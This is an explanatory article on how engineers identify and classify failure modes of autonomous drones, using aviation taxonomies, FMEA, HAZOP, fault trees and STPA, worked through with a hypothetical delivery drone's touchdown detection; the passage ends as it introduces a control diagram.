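# Identifying failure modes of autonomous drones and other autonomous systems

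## What a failure mode is and which ones aviation has already listed

An autonomous drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board that uses sensors and software to decide, for at least part of its flight, where to go and what to do next. Operators use them to deliver parcels, inspect bridges, survey crops and spot wildfires. Driverless cars and self-navigating ships are also autonomous systems. Before anyone can judge whether one of these machines is safe enough to work near people, engineers have to find out how it can go wrong. For an airliner, they start from lists of failures compiled over decades of service. There is no agreed list yet for machines that perceive and decide for themselves, so much of the safety work is building one.

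### The basic terms

A small delivery drone descends over a garden, measuring its height with a downward-pointing laser. Moisture in the laser's housing is a fault, which is a defect in the machine that may never matter. If the laser starts to give wrong heights, that is a failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". This includes a part that works incorrectly as well as one that stops working.

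A failure mode is a way a part can fail. A drone's laser height sensor, for example, might stop sending readings, repeat its last one, read two metres too high, or report touchdown while the drone is airborne. A wet housing could cause all four, yet they need different remedies. Software can easily detect missing readings, but a false touchdown report looks the same as a true one, so the software may stop the motors in flight.

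A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad but possible conditions, in this case a drone with stopped motors ten metres above a garden. An accident is the harm that follows, such as a wrecked drone, or an injured person if someone is in the garden. A failure taxonomy is an agreed classification of failure modes. It allows an analyst who lists "false touchdown" in a table before the first flight and an investigator who finds one in the flight data to record it under the same category.

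The FAA distinguishes errors from failures, though errors may cause failures. An error is a wrong action or omission by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. This distinction works well for a hydraulic pump but less well for the drone. Suppose the laser is dry and accurate, but the software mistakes a trampoline for a lawn and the drone lands on it. No part has broken, so under the FAA's wording this is most naturally a development error, and an engineer could check the whole parts list without finding it. For autonomous machines, the term "failure mode" therefore has to include wrong decisions as well as failures of parts and functions.

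### What conventional aviation has inherited

Aviation's oldest lists of failure modes cover individual parts. The US military set out a procedure for listing part failures in 1949, and reliability engineers have added to the lists ever since. An electrical contact, for example, can stick open, short or work intermittently, and an axle can bend or break. Catalogues such as FMD-97 also record how often each kind of component fails in each way, which gives analysts proportions to start from. Analysts use these entries in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a bottom-up table of each part's failure modes and their effects. The catalogues are useful for a drone's motors, connectors and wiring, but much less so for its computers. This limit predates drones. The FAA considers an exhaustive part-by-part FMEA unfeasible for modern microchip-based equipment, so analysts often list failures of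 functions instead and make cautious assumptions to cover the lost detail.

Accident investigators instead classify what happened to the aircraft. Their common list comes from a team founded in 1999 by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government and industry leaders, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) has 36 categories, including bird strikes, icing, runway excursions and loss of control in flight. An event can have several codes, so an engine failure that leads to a loss of control goes under both headings. The categories are coarse by design. An investigator coding the false touchdown would enter a system or component failure and, if the loss of control followed directly from it, nothing else. The code would not show whether the laser had given a wrong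 reading or none.

The most elaborate method inherited from aviation is a process for assessing a new design. The standards body SAE International describes it in ARP4761A, issued in December 2023 as the first revision since 1996. Engineers begin with a Functional Hazard Assessment (FHA), an early list of how each function can fail and how severe the effect would be. To show that the design is good enough, they then use FMEA and Fault Tree Analysis, the latter being a top-down diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to one unwanted outcome. Separate studies look for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The FAA circular AC 25.1309-1B, issued in August 2024, explains how an applicant can use such methods to satisfy the regulation on aircraft systems. It accepts the ARP4761 methods as valid but does not require them.

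The first step relies heavily on past experience. If a system is simple and resembles approved ones, the FAA lets engineers take its failure conditions from the service record of its predecessors. For a complex system, they must think through the possible failures systematically, alone and in combination, and the FAA relies on "experienced engineering judgment" to ensure that the result is complete. In 1998, a working group warned that techniques made for conventional systems might not cover highly integrated, software-based ones. The FAA's main response was development assurance, meaning planned checks on requirements, design and code that are more rigorous when a possible failure would be more severe.

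### Severity classes and their targets

The process assigns each failure condition to a severity class. A failure condition is roughly a failure or combination of failures, together with its effect on the aircraft and people. More severe conditions must be rarer, and the FAA expresses the targets as an average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
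| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; significantly more work for the crew; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required |
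| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |

These figures apply to transport category aeroplanes, broadly airliners and larger business jets. A target of 10⁻⁹ means once in a billion flight hours. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so they allowed 10⁻⁷ for all such causes together. Checking that total one hazard at a time proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than one hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which gave each condition 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

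The last step assumes a certain number of catastrophic conditions. A design with a thousand of them, each exactly on target, would reach 10⁻⁶ in total, ten times the allowance. A condition that nobody has thought of gets no share of the allowance and is not checked. But the FAA does not rely on the arithmetic alone. It does not allow any single failure to lead to catastrophe, however improbable the calculation makes it, and it does not accept a low calculated probability if experience shows that the condition can occur. The agency has kept the Concorde values because this mixture of rules and numbers has kept safety in service acceptable. That is decent evidence for airliners but little evidence for aircraft with a different design and a much shorter service record.

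The classes also fit drones poorly because they assume there are people on board. Gao, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations*, distinguish two main sources of drone risk, collisions and harm to people or structures on the ground. They also point out that drones vary far more than piloted aircraft in size, configuration and operating conditions, and doubt that one set of rules could suit all drones. Under the airliner scheme, the FAA normally rates as catastrophic any condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing. Applied to the delivery drone, that rule would put a motor failure over an empty field in the same class as the loss of a full airliner.

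The FAA also lets an applicant cite the crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it as a reason for a less severe rating, though not as a substitute for sound design. It does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If specialists find that the crew will recognise the warning and can respond without an excessive workload, the analyst may assume that the response succeeds. The analyst can't make that assumption when there is no pilot on board, so the engineers have to show that software, or a remote operator connected by radio, will recognise the failure and respond to it.

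### The parts of an autonomous drone

Most autonomous drones divide the work of flying roughly as shown here. The last column continues the delivery drone example.

| Part | What it does | Who did it with a pilot aboard | One failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Measures the surroundings and the aircraft's own motion | The pilot's eyes, with instruments | Reports touchdown while airborne |
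| State estimation | Combines the readings into one estimate of position, attitude and speed | The pilot, by cross-checking instruments against the view, with help from onboard computers | Follows a drifting sensor and discards a correct one |
| Planning | Chooses a route and a landing spot | The pilot | Accepts a trampoline as lawn |
| Control | Turns the plan into motor commands | The pilot's hands, or an autopilot under the pilot's eye | Overcorrects after a gust and starts to swing |
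| Contingency logic | Decides when to give up the plan and hover, return or land | The pilot, from training and checklists | Starts an emergency landing above an obstacle |
| Remote supervision | Lets a person on the ground watch and step in | No equivalent; the pilot was on board | Delivers a "stop" command too late |

Control has shifted least from pilots to software, since autopilots have long flown airliners. The larger change is that software must now notice when something is wrong and decide what to do about it. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (Hashim, 2025) explains that the first drones, which date from the First World War, flew poorly partly because they had no pilot to correct for drifting sensors or for aerodynamic effects that their designers had not modelled. Designers now write that correction into software. For example, when a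 drone loses its satellite positioning signal, it has no pilot to look out of the window, so backup algorithms typically estimate its position from a camera and motion sensors until the signal returns. The backup has failure modes of its own, which also need to be listed.

Planning failures are difficult to define for a different reason. Hashim describes the search for a safe path as a problem with several competing goals and no single best solution. An engineer can tell that a frozen height reading is wrong by comparing it with the true height. But someone must write down a standard before an engineer can judge whether a detour was too cautious or a landing spot too close to a fence.

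The remote supervisor keeps part of the pilot's old job, and how much depends on the operation. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the FAA's Part 107 rules require a pilot or a network of observers to keep most commercial drones in continuous view unless the operator has a waiver. On longer flights, the supervisor has to rely on data from the drone and ground equipment.

### A crash without a broken part

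The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a test of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone at Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025. The MK30 has six electric motors and weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kg). Amazon was testing a function called Safe Contingent Land during the climb that follows a delivery. As part of the test, staff left a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 while it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to a stop on the ground nearby. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and flew into the ground. Nobody was hurt.

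Amazon reported no mechanical failure or malfunction before the accident. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the unmanned aircraft system's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle". It also assigned two coded findings, the short labels that make accidents searchable. One is "Environmental issues", for the ground equipment. The other is "Personnel issues", with the detail "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the NTSB describes no control input by the MK30's remote pilot. According to the narrative, the aircraft avoided one object by descending onto another and later took off again by itself. Someone who counts accidents by finding code would instead count this one as a problem with a pilot's control of the aircraft.

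One code on one minor accident is weak evidence. The NTSB did not travel to the scene or explain its choice of code, and a remote pilot was formally in charge of the flight. Still, the two failure modes an engineer would most want to account for in the next design appear only in the prose.

### What investigators have added for drones

The taxonomies had begun to cover drones well before that crash. According to the reference entry *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, the joint team was founded in 1999 partly because older schemes often left out the hazards of new technology. In 2011 CAST/ICAO added failures of launch and recovery equipment and of the datalink, the radio connection between drone and ground. In 2013 they extended the definition of "occurrence" to unmanned aircraft that have a design or operational approval, and told coders not to count a drone's intentional ground impact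 as controlled flight into terrain. The 2017 edition covers exhausted batteries and the loss of lift that can occur when a multi-rotor drone sinks into its own downwash.

The period in which an event can count as an accident also differs for unmanned aircraft. For an aircraft with people on board, it runs from when the first person boards until the last one leaves. For an unmanned aircraft, ICAO's *Occurrence Reporting* defines it as running from when the aircraft is ready to move until it has come to rest at the end of the flight and its main propulsion has shut down. The period therefore includes an uncommanded takeoff after a drone has landed, if its motors have not shut down.

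The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* includes entries specifically for drones. One covers datalink loss, and a group covers other aircraft's encounters with drones, divided into collisions, near encounters and sightings. The taxonomy's top-level groups are modelled on ADREP, ICAO's larger reporting taxonomy, which ICAO is updating.

Most of these additions concern equipment that drones have and airliners lack, or the danger that a drone poses to other aircraft. Bad decisions by the aircraft itself are harder to classify. The ATSB puts loss of control and collision with terrain in its "Operational" group, which is reserved for occurrences with a human element, while its "Technical" group requires a failed component or system. The CAST/ICAO category for abrupt manoeuvres covers only those a flight crew makes intentionally. Neither scheme has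 a category for an aircraft that misjudges its surroundings or picks the wrong manoeuvre while all its parts are working. Such an event can be recorded as pilot handling, system failure or "other", depending on who classifies it.

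## Listing failures by function, part and deviation

Engineers can list a drone's possible failures before it has flown by starting from what it should do, from its parts, from the messages between those parts, or from one accident they want to prevent. Each starting point has its own method, and the delivery drone's function "detect touchdown and stop the motors" is enough to show how they work. In this invented design, when the drone's laser reports touchdown, the landing software sends the message "on ground" to the motor controllers, which stop the propellers.

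### Failures of the function

Engineers can carry out a Functional Hazard Assessment (FHA) before they have chosen any parts. The process relies mainly on experts and produces a table, according to *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a NASA Ames Research Center paper by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues. For each function, the experts list the phases of flight, the ways the function can fail, the effects and the mitigations. They do this for the whole aircraft and then for each system, and revise the table as the design changes.

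To fill in the severity column, drone engineers need classes that do not assume people on board. *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), provides classes for drone operations at levels V and VI, the top two of Europe's six risk levels. A failure condition is catastrophic if EASA would expect it to kill at least one person. It is hazardous if it causes the loss of the drone but is unlikely to kill anyone, or if it greatly reduces the safety margin. EASA expects a crash inside the planned flight area to kill someone unless the operator can show otherwise, for instance by keeping bystanders out of the landing area.

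Suppose the delivery drone flies over a city at level V. An analyst might fill in the table like this:

| Failure of the function | Cruise over houses | Landing in a garden | Landing at a fenced depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost: touchdown never detected | No safety effect, since the function is not in use | Hazardous: propellers keep spinning within the customer's reach | Minor: staff stop the motors by radio |
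| False: motors stop in the air | Catastrophic: the drone falls on a street | Catastrophic: the drone falls where the customer may be standing | Hazardous: the drone breaks, with no bystanders beneath it |
| Late: motors stop seconds after touchdown | No safety effect | Major: the drone may skid or tip over | Minor: the drone may scrape the landing pad |

These ratings are judgements, and another analyst might move some of them by a class. The catastrophic ratings have some support from EASA, which also rates the accidental triggering of a flight termination system, a device that deliberately ends a flight, as catastrophic. A remote supervisor does not justify lowering them, because EASA lets an applicant count on the remote crew only if they have time to act, and a drone falls ten metres in about 1.4 seconds.

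The severity class determines how often a failure condition may occur. At level V, a catastrophic condition may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour and a hazardous one 10⁻⁵ times. At level VI, the limits are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The catastrophic limits are ten to a hundred times looser than the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹. EASA shares the FAA's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe, so a drone with one laser would not comply, however reliable the laser was. The class also determines how much analysis EASA expects. Minor conditions need no formal analysis, but hazardous and catastrophic ones need both reasoning and numbers.

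Analysts can only list the failures of functions they have thought of. According to Mbaye and colleagues, ARP4761A specifies the table's columns and gives examples, but provides very little help with identifying functions, so the functions often vary with the expert. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, tried to give drone designers a common starting point with its *Generic Functional Hazard Assessment (FHA) for UAS and RPAS* (2020). It adapted a list of core functions from a draft of ARP4761A and assessed each function separately. It found this difficult because drone configurations vary so much that analysts can't always treat the essential functions as independent, and it added rules for adapting the table. According to the summary in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the document concentrates on severity and leaves probability targets to be set for specific configurations.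 It is a useful checklist of functions, but designers still have to work out what each failure would do to their particular drone.

### Failures of the part

A Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) starts with the failures of individual parts and traces their effects up to the whole aircraft. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides it into four tasks. The analyst sets the scope, lists the failure modes of each block in the design, works out their causes and effects, and scores each mode by its worst potential consequence. The analyst usually gives each mode a score from 1 to 10 for severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D). The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the analyst addresses the modes with the highest numbers first.

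For the laser height sensor, with invented scores, the table might read:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the drone | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops sending readings | Loose connector | Software notices and abandons the landing | 3 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| Repeats its last reading | Sensor's processor freezes | Drone descends without slowing and lands hard | 6 | 3 | 5 | 90 |
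| Reads two metres too high | Poor calibration | Drone reaches the ground too fast and the motors keep running | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 |
| Reports touchdown while airborne | Moisture in the housing | Motors stop and the drone falls | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

A bent landing leg and a drone falling on a customer receive the same score. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022), a study of electricity networks, describes this as a general weakness, because analysts can ignore a high-risk mode when different combinations of scores give the same number. Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products. Multiplying the three scores also gives them equal importance, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* (2020) describes as not always realistic. Halving the severity score has the same effect as halving the detection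 score, although a severity of 10 is not twice a severity of 5 in any measurable sense. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) notes that the scales also differ between companies, projects and products, so comparing a 180 from one drone maker with a 180 from another is of little use.

The two studies that criticise the numbers favour fuzzy logic, a mathematical way of working with verbal ratings such as "rather likely". Aviation's severity classes are a simpler alternative. Under EASA's rules, engineers must design out a catastrophic single failure even if it scores low for occurrence. The risk priority number can still help a team decide which of many moderate problems to fix first.

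The rows are more useful than the scores, and engineers can write them for complicated sensors too. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies FMEA to the cameras of driverless cars, partly because the finished table can help engineers trace later faults. But the FAA observes that a bottom-up FMEA typically identifies only the dominant failure modes, such as "loss of command signal". Its example of an obscure one is an intermittent short circuit that keeps a monitor from detecting a wrong signal. On the drone, a laser that gives false readings only intermittently might pass a check that catches a steady error. The FAA also recommends working down from the accident to find where an obscure failure could do the most damage.

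### Deviations in the message

Neither table looks closely at what passes between the parts. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a team takes an intended behaviour and applies a set of guidewords to it, and for each one asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. The guidewords below come from Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, a paper from BAE Systems and Loughborough University about a drone that avoids other aircraft by itself. Applied to the message "on ground", they might give:

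| Guideword | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The message never arrives | Propellers keep spinning in the garden |
| Wrong | The software sends it in flight | The drone falls |
| Early | The software sends it when one leg touches a slope | The drone rolls downhill |
| Late | It arrives five seconds after touchdown | A gust tips the drone over while its motors run |
| Less | It lasts a fraction of a second, then disappears | The motors stop and restart beside the customer |
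| More | It persists after the next takeoff command | The motors cut out just after the drone lifts off |
| Conflicting | The laser indicates ground while the motion sensor indicates descent | The outcome depends on which one the software trusts |
| Other than | The drone is resting on something other than ground, such as a trampoline | The motors stop on a surface that may move or collapse |

The FHA already contained "no", "wrong" and "late". The other five rows are new, and one of them covers the trampoline, which a parts list misses. Downes and Chung listed "other than" among the guidewords they did not use in their study. They think a HAZOP's success depends largely on which guidewords the team chooses and which quantities it applies them to. A team that drops a guideword to save time leaves out the possible failures that would have been listed under it.

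Downes and Chung's main example applies the guideword "no" to the command "manoeuvre to avoid". The drone is near the edge of controlled airspace in poor visibility when a light aircraft heads for the same landmark at the same height. The cause is that the drone fails to detect the other aircraft, and the consequence is that it does not turn. In response, Downes and Chung required the drone to keep at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) away horizontally and not to depend on air traffic control to do so. The row also contains the verbal category "extremely remote", which was not calculated. They explain that a HAZOP is a qualitative study of what would happen after a deviation and does not calculate how often one occurs.

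HAZOP is slow because a group of experts has to reason through every row. For air traffic services, the recommended group size is five to seven people, including a leader, a recorder, an operations expert and users of the system. HAZOP was already recommended practice in air traffic control when Downes and Chung wrote, but they found no mention of it in the ARP4754 and ARP4761 guidelines for aircraft systems. They argue that a drone blurs the boundary between the two fields because its functions are spread across the aircraft, the radio link and the ground station. The method also assumes a continuous process with a normal operating range. "More" and "less" have an obvious meaning for the flow in a pipe, but a team has to decide what they mean for a message that is either present or absent.

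### Combinations of failures

For a Fault Tree Analysis (FTA), the engineer picks one unwanted outcome and works down to its possible causes. The obvious choice here is "the motors stop in the air because the drone wrongly registers a landing". To comply with EASA's ban on catastrophic single failures, the drone now has three lasers, A, B and C, and its software sends "on ground" only if at least two of them indicate touchdown.

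The unwanted outcome sits at the top of the tree, above an OR gate. It occurs if the landing software sends "on ground" without a valid vote, or if at least two lasers report a false touchdown. The laser branch has a two-of-three voting gate, with one basic event under it for each laser. A basic event is one that the analyst does not break down further.

A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would also cause the top event. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a formal language for questioning fault trees, gives this definition in mathematical form. False reports from A, B and C together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because A and B would have been enough. This tree has four minimal cut sets: A with B, A with C, B with C, and the software error alone. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) notes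 that small cut sets point to a system's vulnerabilities, and the smallest one here is the software error.

The lasers are easier to quantify. Suppose each gives a false touchdown with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, that failures are independent, and that someone confirms before each one-hour flight that all three lasers work. The probability that a particular pair fails in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. There are three pairs, so the probability that at least two lasers fail is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This is more than 3,000 times lower than the probability that a single laser fails, and it is within the level V limit of 10⁻⁷ but above the level VI limit of 10⁻⁸.

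The check before each flight is important. Suppose laser A sticks on "touchdown", the other two outvote it, and nobody notices. From then on, a false report from either B or C is enough to stop the motors. The probability of a false shutdown rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, twice that of a drone with a single healthy laser. Engineers call a failure latent if nothing reveals it when it occurs. EASA wants designers to avoid any pair of failures that can cause a catastrophe when one of them is latent, and does not accept periodic inspections as a substitute for practical, reliable monitoring. For airliners, the FAA accepts a remaining latent failure of this kind if, among other conditions, its rate multiplied by the time it can stay hidden is no more than 1/1000. For this laser, the longest allowed time would be ten flight hours.

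### Failures with a shared cause

The figure of 3 × 10⁻⁸ also assumes that the lasers have nothing in common. In practice they may sit in the same wet housing, draw power from the same circuit and run the same internal software. Suppose 5% of each laser's false touchdowns come from a cause that affects all three at once. If *p* is the failure probability of one laser and β is the shared fraction, the probability of a false vote is approximately

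3 × [(1 − β)*p*]² + β*p*

With *p* = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.05, the independent pairs contribute 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ and the shared cause contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, with more than 99% from the shared cause. This is about 170 times the earlier result and 50 times the level V limit.

Better voting would hardly help. A fourth laser in the same housing would leave the figure at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Lasers ten times as reliable would lower it to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still too high. With the original lasers, the shared fraction would have to fall below about 0.07%, or one false touchdown in 1,400, for the design to meet the limit. A fraction that small would be very hard to demonstrate by testing, because engineers would first have to observe thousands of false touchdowns. A better option is to replace one or two of the lasers with a different kind of sensor, such as a pressure switch in the landing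 legs.

The 5% is an illustrative assumption, and the FAA gives no standard percentage. Both agencies count a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The three wet lasers therefore break the ban on catastrophic single failures. This rule is strict, but it means that nobody has to calculate a probability or agree on a percentage.

Engineers look for shared causes using three kinds of study described by the FAA. A zonal safety analysis examines parts that sit close together. An engineer inspecting the drone's belly, for example, might notice that a leak there would reach all three lasers. A particular risk analysis traces one outside event, such as a lightning or bird strike, through every system it could affect. In a common mode analysis, engineers check the independence that the fault tree assumes, looking for problems such as a design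 error in all three sensors or a technician who calibrates them all with the same faulty tool. The FAA adds that these studies may reveal failure modes that nobody would otherwise have foreseen, so engineers can use them to extend the list of failures as well as to correct the calculations.

### Published analyses of drones

*Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk*, from Airbus's drone traffic research project Altiscope, contains two of the more detailed public fault trees for small drones. The project began with the case of a battery-powered multi-rotor taking photographs near a large airport. In the tree for loss of control, a failure in any of four branches (hardware, weather, maintenance or flyaway) can lead to a crash, although each branch includes a fixed chance that the drone remains controllable.

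A flyaway is a flight in which the drone leaves its intended area and nobody can bring it back. Project Altiscope put four problems under that branch: compass error, a lost or delayed radio link, a home point that the drone can't reach against the wind, and loss of satellite positioning. At least two must occur together to cause a flyaway. A drone that loses only satellite positioning can still follow its operator's commands to land, and one that loses only its radio link can still navigate home, but a drone that loses both can do neither.

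The team did not have failure rates for particular drones, and some of that data, such as how often a given battery fails, probably belongs to the manufacturers. The team instead assigned values that seemed reasonable and calculated how much each event influenced the result. One measure rates an event's contribution to the overall risk from 0 to 1. An impact that damages a motor arm or rotor scored 0.21, and each of the four weather events scored 0.14. Faults in the compass, the radio link and satellite positioning scored less than 0.0001 for the whole tree, but between 0.28 and 0.45 within the flyaway branch.

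The ranking is only as reliable as its input values. All four weather events have the same score because the team assumed the same value for each, 0.01, and put them at the same level of the tree. The team acknowledges that its assumed values have a significant influence. It also found its results consistent with an earlier tree by Hammer and colleagues, but trees with similar structures tend to produce similar results even if those results are wrong.

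The very low scores for flyaway problems are also doubtful because they come largely from requiring two problems to coincide, which is rare only if the problems are independent. In one of Project Altiscope's own scenarios, a nearby radio transmitter breaks the link and disturbs the compass at the same time, and the drone sets off for home in the wrong direction. That single cause satisfies the two-of-four gate. The tree lists interference with the compass and with satellite signals as separate events. Multiplying their probabilities would give far too low a figure near a transmitter that affects both, so the list of events is more trustworthy than the ranking.

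Project Altiscope's other tree covers crashes in which the drone remains under control. Such a crash requires two of three events: a conflict between two aircraft, a human error, and a failure of the collision-avoidance equipment. Events involving operators' training, skill and judgement scored highest, at 0.14 each. Avoidance commands that require a faster or sharper manoeuvre than the drone can make scored 0.13. In those cases, the sensors may be working correctly but the command comes too late.

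*Battery-Electric Powertrain System Design for the HorizonUAM Multirotor Air Taxi Concept* (2023) had firmer inputs because it concerns motors, batteries and controllers. Its engineers took component failure rates from published sources, including 9.31 × 10⁻⁵ for a battery, and calculated that a drive unit without backup would lose its rotor with a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. They then added redundancy and limited how often each flight control computer could fail. With these changes, the expected rate of a different failure, a rotor running incorrectly, was 2.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. They also used minimal cut sets to look for common causes, which is essential for a figure that low because a shared cause with a probability of only 10⁻⁸ per hour would be about forty times as large.

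Chowdhury (2023), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs)*, a thesis at the University of Alberta, combined HAZOP and FMEA. She worked with a Canadian space data company that uses drones to photograph farms and find methane leaks in pipelines, and examined each phase of the mission from initialisation to landing. Her list includes wind gusts at takeoff, flat batteries in the remote control, radio interference, ice, and a calibration sheet left outside the flight path. Some entries, such as fields too large for the software to process, threaten the survey but not anyone's safety. Chowdhury ranked the failures by risk priority, estimated how well different controls would work, and had industry experts review the ones she chose. Their approval is reasonable evidence that the controls are sensible, but they may have overlooked the same things she did. The work also produced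 a checklist for the company's operators.

Engineers now also learn these methods using drones as examples. In *Fault Tree Analysis applied to an Autonomous Drone System*, Mailland (2025) shows students how to analyse the loss of a simplified autonomous drone, working from basic failures to minimal cut sets and a rough probability of loss.

### Software without a failure rate

The delivery drone's fault tree still lacks a probability for one cut set, in which the landing software sends "on ground" without a valid vote. Analysts can look up failure rates for batteries and connectors because these parts age or corrode, and large groups of them fail at measurable rates. Software doesn't wear out, so an analyst can't look up its failure rate in the same way. A software error causes the same mistake every time the same conditions occur, and the software works correctly the rest of the time.

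A fleet's records may still show software problems at a steady rate, say one for every 10,000 flights, but that rate depends on how often the triggering conditions occur. If heavy rain triggers the error, the rate will jump when the operator expands to a wetter city, even if the code stays the same. Redundancy does not help much, because three copies of the same program given the same readings will make the same mistake. The shared fraction β is therefore 100%.

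Decision logic can also do harm without any error in the code. Suppose the software is specified to stop the motors when two lasers indicate touchdown for a fifth of a second. The drone descends beside a tall hedge, the lasers detect dense leaves a few centimetres below, and the motors stop in mid-air. The lasers measured correctly and the program followed its specification. The fault tree includes this event only if an analyst has already thought of hedges, and even then its probability depends on the gardens where the drone lands.

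Aviation regulators don't usually assign a probability to software errors. The FAA applies its numerical targets only to contributors that are "statistically controllable", and relies on development assurance for software errors. EASA does the same for complex drone systems, which can be impossible or impractical to test exhaustively. The assurance it requires depends on the severity of the failure a function can contribute to. At levels V and VI, the function gets assurance level B if that failure is catastrophic, C if it is hazardous and D if it is major. A false touchdown over a garden is catastrophic, so the landing function and its software would start at B. EASA allows lower levels if the architecture provides protection, but at least two of the contributing elements must then reach C and none may fall below D.

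An invented failure rate for software would make the fault tree look complete without making the drone any safer, whereas checks on requirements and code can find real mistakes. Complicated software can also fail in simple ways. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of wind shear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning. Similarly, the touchdown function can detect touchdown falsely, late or not at all, however complicated its program, and the engineers can design protection against each of these failures.

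The argument is weaker for a function such as choosing a landing spot, where there is no short list of wrong answers. Rigour also depends on the FHA. If it has no row for "accepts an unsafe surface as lawn", the software that judges surfaces may get a lower assurance level than it needs, and testers will have no requirement to check it against. Mbaye and colleagues argue more generally that a poor FHA can produce the wrong requirements, and that a system that passes rigorous tests against them can still be unsafe.

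Even the conventional reply is not available in this form for a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. EASA excludes artificial intelligence and machine learning from its 2025 document, says they may need their own demonstration of compliance, and advises applicants who plan to use them to contact the agency early.

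## Listing unsafe commands with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

When the delivery drone stops its motors above a hedge, its lasers, software and motor controllers are all working as designed. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that machines that rely heavily on software are prone to accidents like this. She treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or program in charge of a process gives the wrong command for the situation or omits a necessary one. A broken part is only one possible reason for such an error. She built a method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on this idea.

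In a handbook for engineers new to the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a spacecraft that failed in almost the same way as the drone. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed, and it used sensitive sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. According to the handbook, the software registered these signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

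A Tupolev airliner had the opposite problem in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the aircraft's systems did not deploy the thrust reversers. The pilots, who expected the reversers to work, applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

Leveson and Thomas explain that FMEA and fault trees study parts or events separately, which works only if the parts behave the same alone as together and if feedback loops and other indirect effects don't matter. They accept that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment. On the Mars lander, the leg sensors and the software could each have passed a test alone.

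### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

An STPA starts with the losses that the people involved want to prevent. For the delivery drone, these might be injury, damage to property and a failed delivery. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to them:

- **H1:** the drone is in the air without enough thrust to control its descent.
- **H2:** its propellers are turning within reach of a person.
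- **H3:** it slides or tips over after landing.

"Laser gives a false reading" is a possible cause of H1, so it does not belong on this list of hazards. Naming one cause this early makes it easier to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, which analysts can divide later. Analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint. H1, for example, becomes "the drone must have enough thrust to control its descent whenever it is airborne". The constraint does not specify a solution, because choosing one early, such as a fourth laser, could rule out a better one.

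The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. Controllers with more authority go at the top, commands point down and feedback points up. For the landing, the diagram would contain roughly this:

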